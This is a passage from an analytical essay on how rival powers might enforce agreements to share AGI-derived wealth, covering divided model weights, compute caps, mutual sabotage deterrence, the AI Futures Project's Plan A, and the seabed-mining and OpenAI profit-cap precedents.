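Before long, A would have no reason to reconstruct B's layers. Suppose reconstruction always costs 40 per cent as much as the original training did. Training a new model would then become cheaper after about ten months if training costs fall threefold a year, and after about five months if they fall tenfold. A might not have to train anything if another developer sold an equally good model. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the price of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

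### When one shared model is enough

Dividing the weights stops A from using the shared model without B, but it does not stop A from training another. The division may still be a useful constraint if A and B are near parity, because A would lose the shared model as soon as it broke the agreement, and B could start work on its own replacement at the same time.

If A has a recoverable lead, the constraint depends on how quickly A can replace the model. Suppose the model took six months to train on the two countries' combined chips, and A owns two thirds of them. When it is finished, A would need nine months to train an equal one alone, longer than the 6.9 months needed for a response in Gan's example. A year later, with the same chips, A would need three months if training an equal model took a third as much computation, and less than one month if it took a tenth. The agreement would then be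 much weaker, even if neither side had done anything wrong.

A party's share of the weights matters for longer if the joint model is the strongest in the world and its owners need it to build the next one. AI already seems to help with such work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes an analysis of contributions to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The proportion of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very great effort rose from about 2 to about 8 per cent in the year to mid-2026. This evidence is indirect and covers one software project, not a whole research programme.

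Suppose the research for the next model would take three months with the joint model's help, but six with the best model that A owns alone. Leaving would then delay A by three months. If the countries split the weights of each new model when they finished it, B's share would never be more than one generation old. A's private models might also fall further behind with each generation, so leaving would delay A by longer.

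A has to see the joint model's answers to use them in research, so it could ask the model to design a successor and then secretly train that successor on its own chips. B takes part in every run and could refuse such a request, but only if it knew what A was asking. The multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption that can hide the weights from both countries can also hide A's questions from B. To prevent secret training, the countries would have to let each other see every research question and answer, giving up most of their secrecy about AI research.

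If A gains a decisive lead, it could threaten B with force to get the missing weights. B could delete them first, which would take only moments and be much easier than destroying A's data centres. However, deleting them would hurt A only if A still depended on the joint model. By then, A might already have used the model to design weapons and factories that work without it, and to train a successor of its own. But training a successor takes a lot of compute, which the parties could also divide.

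## Divided computing power and mutual power to disable it

Countries A and B could hold fixed shares of the world's AI chips and let the total grow only as fast as both agreed. If each starts with a million chips and the cap on the total doubles every year, each may have two million a year later. If B then counts 2.1 million in A's data centres, B can either ask A to switch off the extra 100,000 or add the same number itself. This lets B respond in proportion to a small breach instead of having to ignore it or abandon the agreement.

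If the two sides can grow in step, neither wins the race, so the agreement doesn't depend on a winner keeping its promise. Forethought gives three conditions for this. Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities. Growth must be balanced so that no single breach can be decisive. And both sides must be patient enough to value future cooperation over a quick gain, which is the discount-factor condition in repeated-game theory.

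Chips are easier to observe than most sources of strength, but governments still lose track of them. According to Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026), a senior American official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably violating export controls. The US believed the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them.

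A cap could also hold AI development back instead of pacing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. Countries that expect to divide the wealth from AGI would presumably want a cap that rises over time.

### Equal chips, unequal algorithms

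Suppose A and B always have the same number of chips, but A's algorithms double in efficiency every four months and B's every eight.

| Months since signing | A's efficiency | B's efficiency | A's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 times |
| 24 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |

After two years, each of A's chips does the work of eight of B's, and neither side has broken the cap. Their effective computing power would be equal again only if A held one ninth of their combined chips. Few leaders would agree to that, and B would have to see A's algorithms to know to ask for it.

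An eightfold advantage may not be decisive, because compute is only one source of strength and algorithms spread. If B copied each of A's improvements six months later, A's advantage would level off at about 2.8 times. Anthropic, which wants the US to stay ahead, says Chinese laboratories have kept close to American ones through talent, loopholes in export controls, and large-scale copying of American models' abilities. But if A's efficiency doubled every month, the same six-month delay would leave A 64 times ahead.

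Forethought also considers short, renewable terms. With eight-month terms, A would be only twice as far ahead at the first renewal. But the gap would carry over into the next term unless A accepted fewer chips, and A would have more bargaining power at each renewal. Any expiry date also encourages the parties to race for bargaining power, so shorter terms would mean more of these races.

### Who could seize or cut off what

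A cap is easier to enforce if B can act against A's chips when it finds a breach. The parties can arrange this by choosing where to put data centres, who runs them, and who makes the parts.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that the US build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, Chinese troops could take over the American sites and American troops the Chinese ones. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips first, so nobody would end up with them. That would be dangerous, but less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia.

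The host countries would want something in return, such as part ownership or the right to see what the data centres were doing. They could also seize the chips, so the US and China would have to negotiate with them as well as with each other.

A joint project of the kind that Goldstein and Salib propose would divide control over the people and methods as well as the machines. A's algorithms could not become better than B's within the project, because both countries would use the same ones. But either country could still run a better-funded project at home and use what its staff had learned in the joint one. The host government could also seize the site within hours, which is a reason to choose a neutral host or split the work between two sites.

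The AI supply chain is already partly divided. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 and its partners at each stage of the AI industry. It finds that China dominates critical raw materials and leads in energy, the G7 group dominates semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and the two are at parity in AI models. Each side can therefore hurt the other, though the harm would differ in speed and duration, and both are trying to reduce their dependence.

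The arrangements differ a great deal in how fast they would work:

| Arrangement | What B could do to A | How soon A would feel it | What A would keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres near B or on neutral soil | Seize or destroy them | Hours or days, if A could not defend them | Chips at home, and any weights and algorithms it had copied |
| Chips that need B's licence | Stop renewing it | When the current licence ran out | Unlicensed chips |
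| A joint project | Withdraw its staff, or seize the site if B hosts it | Hours to weeks | Methods that A's staff had learned |
| A divided supply chain | Refuse to sell parts or materials | Months or years | All its existing chips |

Cutting off supplies is the least violent of these, but it only stops A's stock of chips from growing. In the example, a year after B stopped selling, better algorithms would let A's existing chips do eight times as much work. Seizing data centres is fast enough to matter in a crisis, but B has to be willing to send soldiers.

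### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would threaten one another's AI projects even without an agreement. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would expect to be dominated, and would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

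The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAIM relies on pre-emption instead of retaliation. A state would act when it saw an imminent threat. Proof of who had disabled a project would matter little, because the risk of losing the project would be a deterrent anyway.

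Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make this stand-off more predictable by discussing which projects they would find intolerable and by responding in steps, starting with mild measures. States would also let rivals see more of what their data centres were doing, and would avoid protecting the centres so heavily that rivals took it as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold off a destabilising race for some years, until states could move to a more stable and verifiable arrangement.

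The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly kept both superpowers vulnerable so that neither would want to strike first. Forethought suggests that AI powers might agree to remain able to disable each other's capabilities. A would then need a much larger lead before breaking the agreement was worth the risk.

The comparison is less comforting in two respects. A power that falls behind in AI must act before its rival's lead is decisive, whereas a lagging nuclear power can still retaliate as long as some of its missiles survive. The treaty also let either side withdraw on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. In the example, A's algorithms would become almost three times as efficient during a notice period of that length.

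### Detection, timing and escalation

The most basic objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. AI improves a little at a time, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a salami-slicing problem, because no single step seems worth a war. They add that states might hide data centres, and that rivals may struggle to assess even a visible project.

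Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AIs designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough trigger. They also think ambiguity can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a reasonable answer when the threat is meant to stop a bid for total dominance, but an agreement to grow in step also has to deal with small excesses, and for that both sides need a numerical limit.

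MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the plan for transparency is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of attack to win the right to inspect each other's projects, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and add formal verification later. They think espionage is effective because security at most AI companies is poor.

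The second dispute is about how quickly automated AI research could produce a decisive advantage. MIRI argues that this might happen before a rival could detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, and that greater transparency would let states set earlier triggers. MIRI would set the triggers much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of enough of them to train the most capable models. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily, but they would also have to give up some of the benefits they had hoped to share.

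Even a timely attack might not achieve much. In war games that MIRI describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress, only more slowly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that stopping a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to continue would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. That is true, but it means MAIM would do more to delay a country than to hold it to a promise.

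Escalation is the most serious worry. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US said it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expected that, they would ignore China's threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and better information would reduce it. They are probably right about its source, but a weaker party's threat does not become credible just because every alternative is also frightening.

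*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney) roughly estimates how likely all this is. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had superintelligence. If so, it gives a 60 per cent chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the US would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. The inputs are personal judgements, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

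Other researchers propose making states harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. A country that can survive a shock has less reason to strike first. But resilience also weakens the leverage that MAIM gives each side over the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage without missiles, deterrence would depend solely on threatening missile attacks.

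### Plan A

The AI Futures Project combines most of these ideas in Plan A, a detailed scenario of an agreement between the US and China. In the project's *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Kokotajlo gives the plan four principles. Countries would ban the rapid progress that comes from automating AI research. Companies would publish how they trained their models and what their research data centres were doing, so that outsiders could see a dangerous project almost at once. Many companies in several countries would reach similar levels of AI. The parties could undo the growth in compute if the agreement collapsed. In the scenario, countries also trade permits under a cap on compute that limits economic growth to one doubling a year.

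Publishing the research would solve much of the problem in the example, because B would soon have A's algorithms. It would not deal with a secret project, but Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of useful compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. A secret project with the remaining 1 per cent would need almost four and a half years to overtake the open projects if it improved its algorithms as fast as A and they improved theirs as slowly as B. That roughly agrees with Kokotajlo's view that such a project would pose little threat within a couple of years but could do a great deal over decades.

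Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to keep the parties from leaving the agreement. The US and China would build their new data centres abroad and use chips that need regular codes from the other country to keep running. If one side began a forbidden project, the other could disable or destroy that side's new data centres, but would expect to lose its own in return.

This expectation is also the plan's main weakness. The prospect of retaliation would deter the country that is supposed to punish a breach, whereas nuclear retaliation deters a first attack. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the US broke the agreement, China might not destroy American data centres, because doing so would bring it a certain and enormous economic loss. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the US could quickly rebuild.

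Whether a government should resort to mutual destruction depends on how much it fears ruin. Suppose B has 5,000 units of resources and would lose 80 per cent of them in a round of mutual destruction. If it does nothing, A will gain a decisive lead with probability *p* and leave B with 1 unit. B should trigger the destruction only when *p* is above 80 per cent if it values resources linearly, but once *p* is above about 19 per cent if it values them logarithmically. The fear of ruin that makes a government want a resource-sharing agreement therefore also makes its threat more believable, provided that the destruction would stop A.

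China might have less reason than the US to punish a breach by the other side, because mutual destruction would widen America's lead. In Plan A, the US has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Each also keeps chips in storage, safe from destruction, in the proportions that existed before the deal, when the US had 80 per cent and China had 8 per cent. If only the stored chips were left, America's advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

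Kokotajlo accepts that a country might be unwilling to carry out the destruction. He thinks this would happen mainly when the danger seemed modest, and that the world would still have gained several years to prepare. He also wants the destruction to do so much economic damage that no country would resort to it over tariffs or an ordinary quarrel. That makes sense for preventing a catastrophe, but it leaves a resource-sharing agreement largely unprotected. If A stopped paying B half its income and did nothing else alarming, B would be very unlikely to wreck both economies to get what it was owed.

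Delay also makes a collapse more dangerous. Forethought calculates that compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, one that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. B might then have only hours to detect a breach, decide and act. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres without human approval, which would bring back the problem of false alarms.

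Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which countries stop building chip factories and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. If the deal failed, they would need time to build more compute. Kokotajlo thinks this is reasonable but points out that algorithms, unlike chips, can't be destroyed once they exist. For a sharing agreement, chips are easier to count and take away than algorithms, but a large stock of them shortens the time to respond if the deal fails. Limiting chips preserves that time, but countries would still compete on algorithms, which are the hardest thing to keep equal between them.

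Other critics doubt that the plan gives the parties enough reason to stay in it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a breach but doesn't give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as relative power changes. A critique also titled *AI 2040* objects that the plan lacks decision-making procedures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that America "makes only good choices" in the scenario. A resource-sharing agreement would have to survive bad choices by a government.

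### Spreading the power to disable

More countries could hold the power to stop a breach. In a multi-sovereign version of deterrence, an international body would run most of the world's advanced compute at a few closely watched sites. If a state breached the agreement, the body could deny it the best models, then all advanced models, and finally ordinary computing power. Member states would each hold a switch, and perhaps 30 per cent of the members would be enough to shut the sites down. States with the means could still attack the sites as a last resort, which would protect member states if someone captured the body.

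Such an arrangement relies less on one frightened rival to carry out a shutdown. If it had ten members including A, at least seven of the other nine would have to refuse before A was safe from one. A would also own less compute outright, so it could take less with it if it left. But any three members could stop everyone's work, either because of a real danger or to extract a better share. Like the joint enforcer, the body would be worth capturing. Above all, the countries with the most chips, which have the least reason to hand them over, would have to do so first.

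The arrangement has trouble with a third great power even if nobody wants an international body. Forethought asks where Europe should put its data centres under Plan A once it catches up. If they were within China's reach but not America's, the US would have to trust China to destroy them when necessary, and China and Europe could agree to leave them intact.

### How long the balance would last

When A and B are near parity, a cap on chips with small penalties should work fairly well. If A exceeds the cap, B can match the extra chips or withhold parts, and neither response is likely to start a war. In the example, problems begin as A's algorithms improve. If A's progress stopped completely *t* months after signing, B would need another *t* months to catch up at its own pace. Delaying A by six months would therefore restore the balance only if B acted within the first six months, and after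 two years B would have to delay A by two years.

If A had a recoverable lead, it could try to remove the threat by defending its data centres abroad or disabling the requirement for codes on its chips. Forethought proposes forbidding each country any military presence near its foreign data centres, which would make them harder to defend. A could also replace the chips with ones from factories at home. These steps would all take time and might alarm B enough to make it act.

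A can outgrow the arrangement without doing either. Suppose that after two years A and B each destroy nine tenths of the other's chips. Both have far less computing power than before, but A is still eight times ahead because its engineers still know its better algorithms and have copies of its files. To restore parity, B would have to destroy seven eighths of A's chips and lose none of its own.

Once A has a decisive lead, B cannot count on being able to disable A's data centres, even if they are next to B's border. A can protect them, or take over B's first. A government planning to leave the agreement would also move its most important work home before revealing its plan.

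## Two real promises to share future wealth: seabed minerals and OpenAI's profits

Nobody has yet used any of these mechanisms to divide future wealth, but people have promised to share wealth of unknown size without them. In 1982 a UN conference agreed that the minerals of the deep ocean floor belonged to everyone, although no company had mined them commercially. In 2019 OpenAI, which had about 100 employees and was not trying to sell products, promised its nonprofit parent all its profits above a limit. Both promises have since changed a great deal, and neither has paid out much.

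### A common heritage on the ocean floor

Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea governs the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction. Parts of this seabed are covered with polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) gives the full text, which makes the seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and bars states and companies from claiming any part of them. The Authority, to which every party to the Convention belongs, grants mining contracts on behalf of humanity and must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

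Few countries had companies that might be able to mine at such depths, so the Convention gave the Authority a mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners had to promise to supply their equipment and know-how to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not get them on the open market. If another firm owned the technology, the miner had to obtain a similar promise from that firm or not use the technology. These duties would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Nobody has mined the international seabed commercially, so the duties would still apply under the original text.

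### The miner divides and the Authority chooses

A company that wants to mine must apply for an area big enough for two mines. It splits the area into two parts it estimates have equal commercial value, and hands over all its data on both, including maps, samples and the metal content of the nodules. The Authority then has 45 days to choose one part to keep for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company gets the other. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Current status of reserved areas with ISA* (2024), a developed state's application for nodules may cover up to 150,000 square kilometres in total.

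This is the same rule as letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice. Suppose the whole area is worth $100 million. If the company openly splits it into parts worth $70 million and $30 million, the Authority takes the $70 million part and the company gets $30 million. An even split would have given the company $50 million.

The company might instead call the parts equal while privately knowing that they are not. Let *V* be the total value, *d* the difference between the two parts, and *p* the chance that the Authority picks the better one. On average the company gets

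*V*/2 − (*p* − ½)*d*

If the Authority is only guessing, *p* is one half and the company still averages $50 million, so it gains nothing by lying and risks getting only $30 million. If the Authority picks the better part 60 per cent of the time, the company averages $46 million.

The company gains from lying only if it can steer the Authority towards the worse part. If hiding its best samples meant the Authority chose correctly only a quarter of the time, the company would average $60 million. The company therefore has to submit all its data, and the Authority can take another 45 days if it asks an independent expert to check that nothing is missing. The rule also works less well when the two sides want different things. A company that already had a mine next door could draw the line so that the part most useful to it looked poor to anyone else.

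Rival powers could use the same rule to divide resources that one of them understands better. If A's scientists knew more than B's about which parts of space were useful, A could draw up two shares and let B choose. A could not then profit by offering B half of space by volume while knowing that the other half held most of the usable energy. The rule would not protect either country from something neither had foreseen, and it would not help B if A were strong enough to keep both shares.

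The timing of the exchange also helps the Authority. Its part becomes a reserved area once it has approved the company's plan for the other part and both have signed the contract, so the company cannot secure its own part first and then withhold the rest. But the Authority receives only an unmined site and data on it. It keeps these sites in a "site bank" (International Seabed Authority, 2019), and they earn nothing until someone with money and equipment mines them.

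### The industrial states get new terms

In 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the Convention because of Part XI. One of the main complaints was that Part XI made the transfer of technology compulsory. The International Seabed Authority (2022) describes Part XI as the hardest part of the Convention to negotiate and the main reason for its rejection. Developing countries had a majority at the conference, but the industrial states had most of the money and technology that seabed mining would need.

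Governments adopted a second agreement in July 1994, a few months before the Convention came into force. The second agreement prevails where the two conflict. It removed the compulsory transfer of technology and the limits on production. The Enterprise and developing countries must now look for technology on the open market or in joint ventures. If they find none, the Authority may ask miners and their governments to help, in ways that protect intellectual property.

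The reserved sites survived, but with weaker protection. A company that contributed a site now has the right of first refusal on any joint venture with the Enterprise there. If the Enterprise does not apply to work the site within 15 years, the company can apply, as long as it offers in good faith to include the Enterprise as a partner. The 15 years begin when the Authority reserves the site or when the Enterprise starts to operate independently, whichever is later. If nobody else can afford to work the site, the company that gave it up may therefore get it back.

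These concessions helped the Convention reach 169 member states and the European Union. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never joined the Convention. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* sets out the opponents' case that the new text kept provisions on technology transfer and the distribution of wealth. The developing countries had given up some of their best terms, and the United States, the most powerful holdout, was still free to mine outside the system.

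### Mining outside the system

In the White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025), President Trump told officials to speed up exploration licences and mining permits for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, issued under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. His stated reasons were national security, the supply of critical minerals and China's growing influence over the seabed. He also asked for a report on whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits was feasible. The US might therefore still share some benefits on its own terms, although it had never accepted the Authority's.

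The first application that American regulators have certified since Trump took office came from the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Two conservation groups sued over that decision in September 2026, arguing that the regulator had published none of the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports that a second firm had passed an early compliance check in June.

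The US has awarded its first leases for deep-sea mineral exploration. A private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026). These leases are in US federal waters, where Part XI does not apply.

Other countries can respond by refusing to recognise the miners' rights. Article 137 of the Convention bars anyone from acquiring seabed minerals outside the system and requires the parties to treat any such claim as void. Those countries could try to keep the metal out of their markets, which would hurt a miner that needed foreign smelters or customers. But Trump's order also aims to build American processing plants, and calls for officials to consider whether the National Defense Stockpile could buy the minerals. If that worked, foreign refusals would matter much less, even if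 the US had no decisive lead over any other country.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and found that it needed billions of dollars for computing power. It therefore created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would negotiate the limit with each of them in advance, and the nonprofit would own any returns above it. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they had invested, and OpenAI expected to offer later investors less. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would reach the limit only after returning $1 billion.

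Let *K* be the sum of all the caps and *R* the total return. The nonprofit gets nothing until *R* passes *K*, and *R* − *K* after that. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report that the earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to about $100 billion in all. The table uses that figure for *K* and compares the cap with the plain 26 per cent stake the nonprofit holds now.

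| Total return | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these numbers, the cap is better for the nonprofit once the total return passes about $135 billion. Later investors had caps too, so the real crossover was higher. If the caps total *K*, the crossover is *K*/0.74, or about $1.35 trillion for caps of $1 trillion. Even then, the nonprofit would have received far more under the cap if OpenAI's AI had taken over a large part of the economy. OpenAI said in 2019 that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and employees.

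Two rules partly protected the promise from the people it constrained. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors. However, OpenAI wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

OpenAI seems to have changed the cap well before the restructuring. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would double in less than four years and reach about 620 times the investment after ten. An investor whose return was below the cap and grew no faster than 20 per cent a year would never reach it.

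### What replaced the cap

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes the sharp public criticism that followed and the calls for the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of any nonprofit registered there. In OpenAI's case, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

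OpenAI still removed the cap when it completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. All of them own ordinary shares, so their stakes gain value in proportion. The Foundation's stake was immediately valuable, whereas the cap might never have paid it anything. In exchange, the Foundation gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI had succeeded on the scale imagined in 2019.

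The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17 per cent a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. The warrant is a little like the old cap, since it is worth most if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, but it does not expire until 2040. If AGI arrives much sooner, whoever controls it could decide what to do with the gains long before then.

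The attorneys general concentrated on control and safety. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell material assets. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. But the Foundation's board can choose to give up its special shares. None of the conditions limits what investors can earn.

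Critics doubt that this control means much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes one, Weissman, calling it "illusory" because no one has seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. The overlap between the boards supports this view. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except the head of the safety committee also sat on the company's board, though a second director was to leave the company's board within a year. The Foundation would therefore have to rely mostly on the company's own directors to challenge the company's strategy.

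So far the public has received little. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it had made about $41 million in grants that year. The grants equal about one four-thousandth of its holdings, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had held the new shares for only two months. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and protection against AI risks. The Foundation may find it easier to raise this money if OpenAI goes public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that the company filed confidentially for a possible listing in June. But each share the Foundation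 sells reduces its claim on anything OpenAI later earns from AGI.

### The clause about declaring AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained another promise about the future. In 2019 OpenAI licensed only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself. The two companies then had to decide how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. Willison traces their answers:

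| Date | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | Microsoft's rights cover only technology from before AGI |
| 2023 | AGI means systems able to earn the earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | Independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI |
| April 2026 | Payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress |

The 2023 definition became public only through press reports. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) notes that people saw this as leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried about a premature declaration. The expert panel reduced that danger. OpenAI (2025) explained that the same deal also made a declaration less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. After a declaration, OpenAI would still stop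 paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.

Six months later the companies removed that effect too. OpenAI (2026) announced that it will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. As recently as February, the companies had jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged.

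An agreement between states would have a bigger problem if it took effect only when AGI arrived, because the leader could keep denying that it had AGI to avoid paying, and no court could overrule it. A fixed share of all income from the date of signing would avoid this dispute, though the parties would still have to agree on what counted as income.

### Who could leave and who could object

In both cases, the strongest parties could reject terms they disliked, and the weaker side kept only part of what it was promised.

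| | Seabed | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could leave | Industrial states could refuse to join, as the US did | Investors could refuse to provide more money |
| Who could object | Other states could deny recognition, and campaigners could sue in US courts | Two attorneys general could go to court, and Microsoft could hold OpenAI to its contract |
| What the weaker party kept | The common-heritage principle and the reserved sites | 26 per cent of the shares, a warrant and formal control |
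| What it lost | Compulsory technology transfer and limits on production | All returns above the cap |

In both cases, the terms changed before there was much wealth to share, whereas the commitment problem is usually pictured as a winner refusing to share afterward. Seabed mining needed the industrial states' technology, and OpenAI needed more capital than it thought it could raise under the old structure. If the weaker side insisted on its original share, it risked getting a share of very little. During a resource-sharing agreement, a leading AI power could likewise tell its rival that it would invest less unless it could keep more. The rival could resist this demand more easily while it could still build advanced AI itself.

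The weaker party did best where the stronger one needed its consent. OpenAI could not restructure without its nonprofit's approval, and two officials with legal powers were monitoring the price. The profit cap was still removed, but the nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion. The members of the Seabed Authority have no comparable veto over American mining, and the US has offered them only a study of whether to share the benefits. This supports using a veto over A's chips to obtain assets that B can hold itself, but B should not expect the original terms to survive every negotiation. With short renewable terms, both sides would at least know when the next negotiation was due, whereas in these cases the stronger parties could reopen the bargain whenever it became inconvenient.

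Two cases are too few to show how often such promises fail. Both are also much milder than the situation a resource-sharing agreement would face after AGI, because nobody had a decisive lead in either. The United States still depends on other countries for trade, and OpenAI has strong competitors and answers to regulators. If OpenAI gained a decisive lead, California's right to 21 days' notice would protect the public only if a court in San Francisco could still make the company obey.
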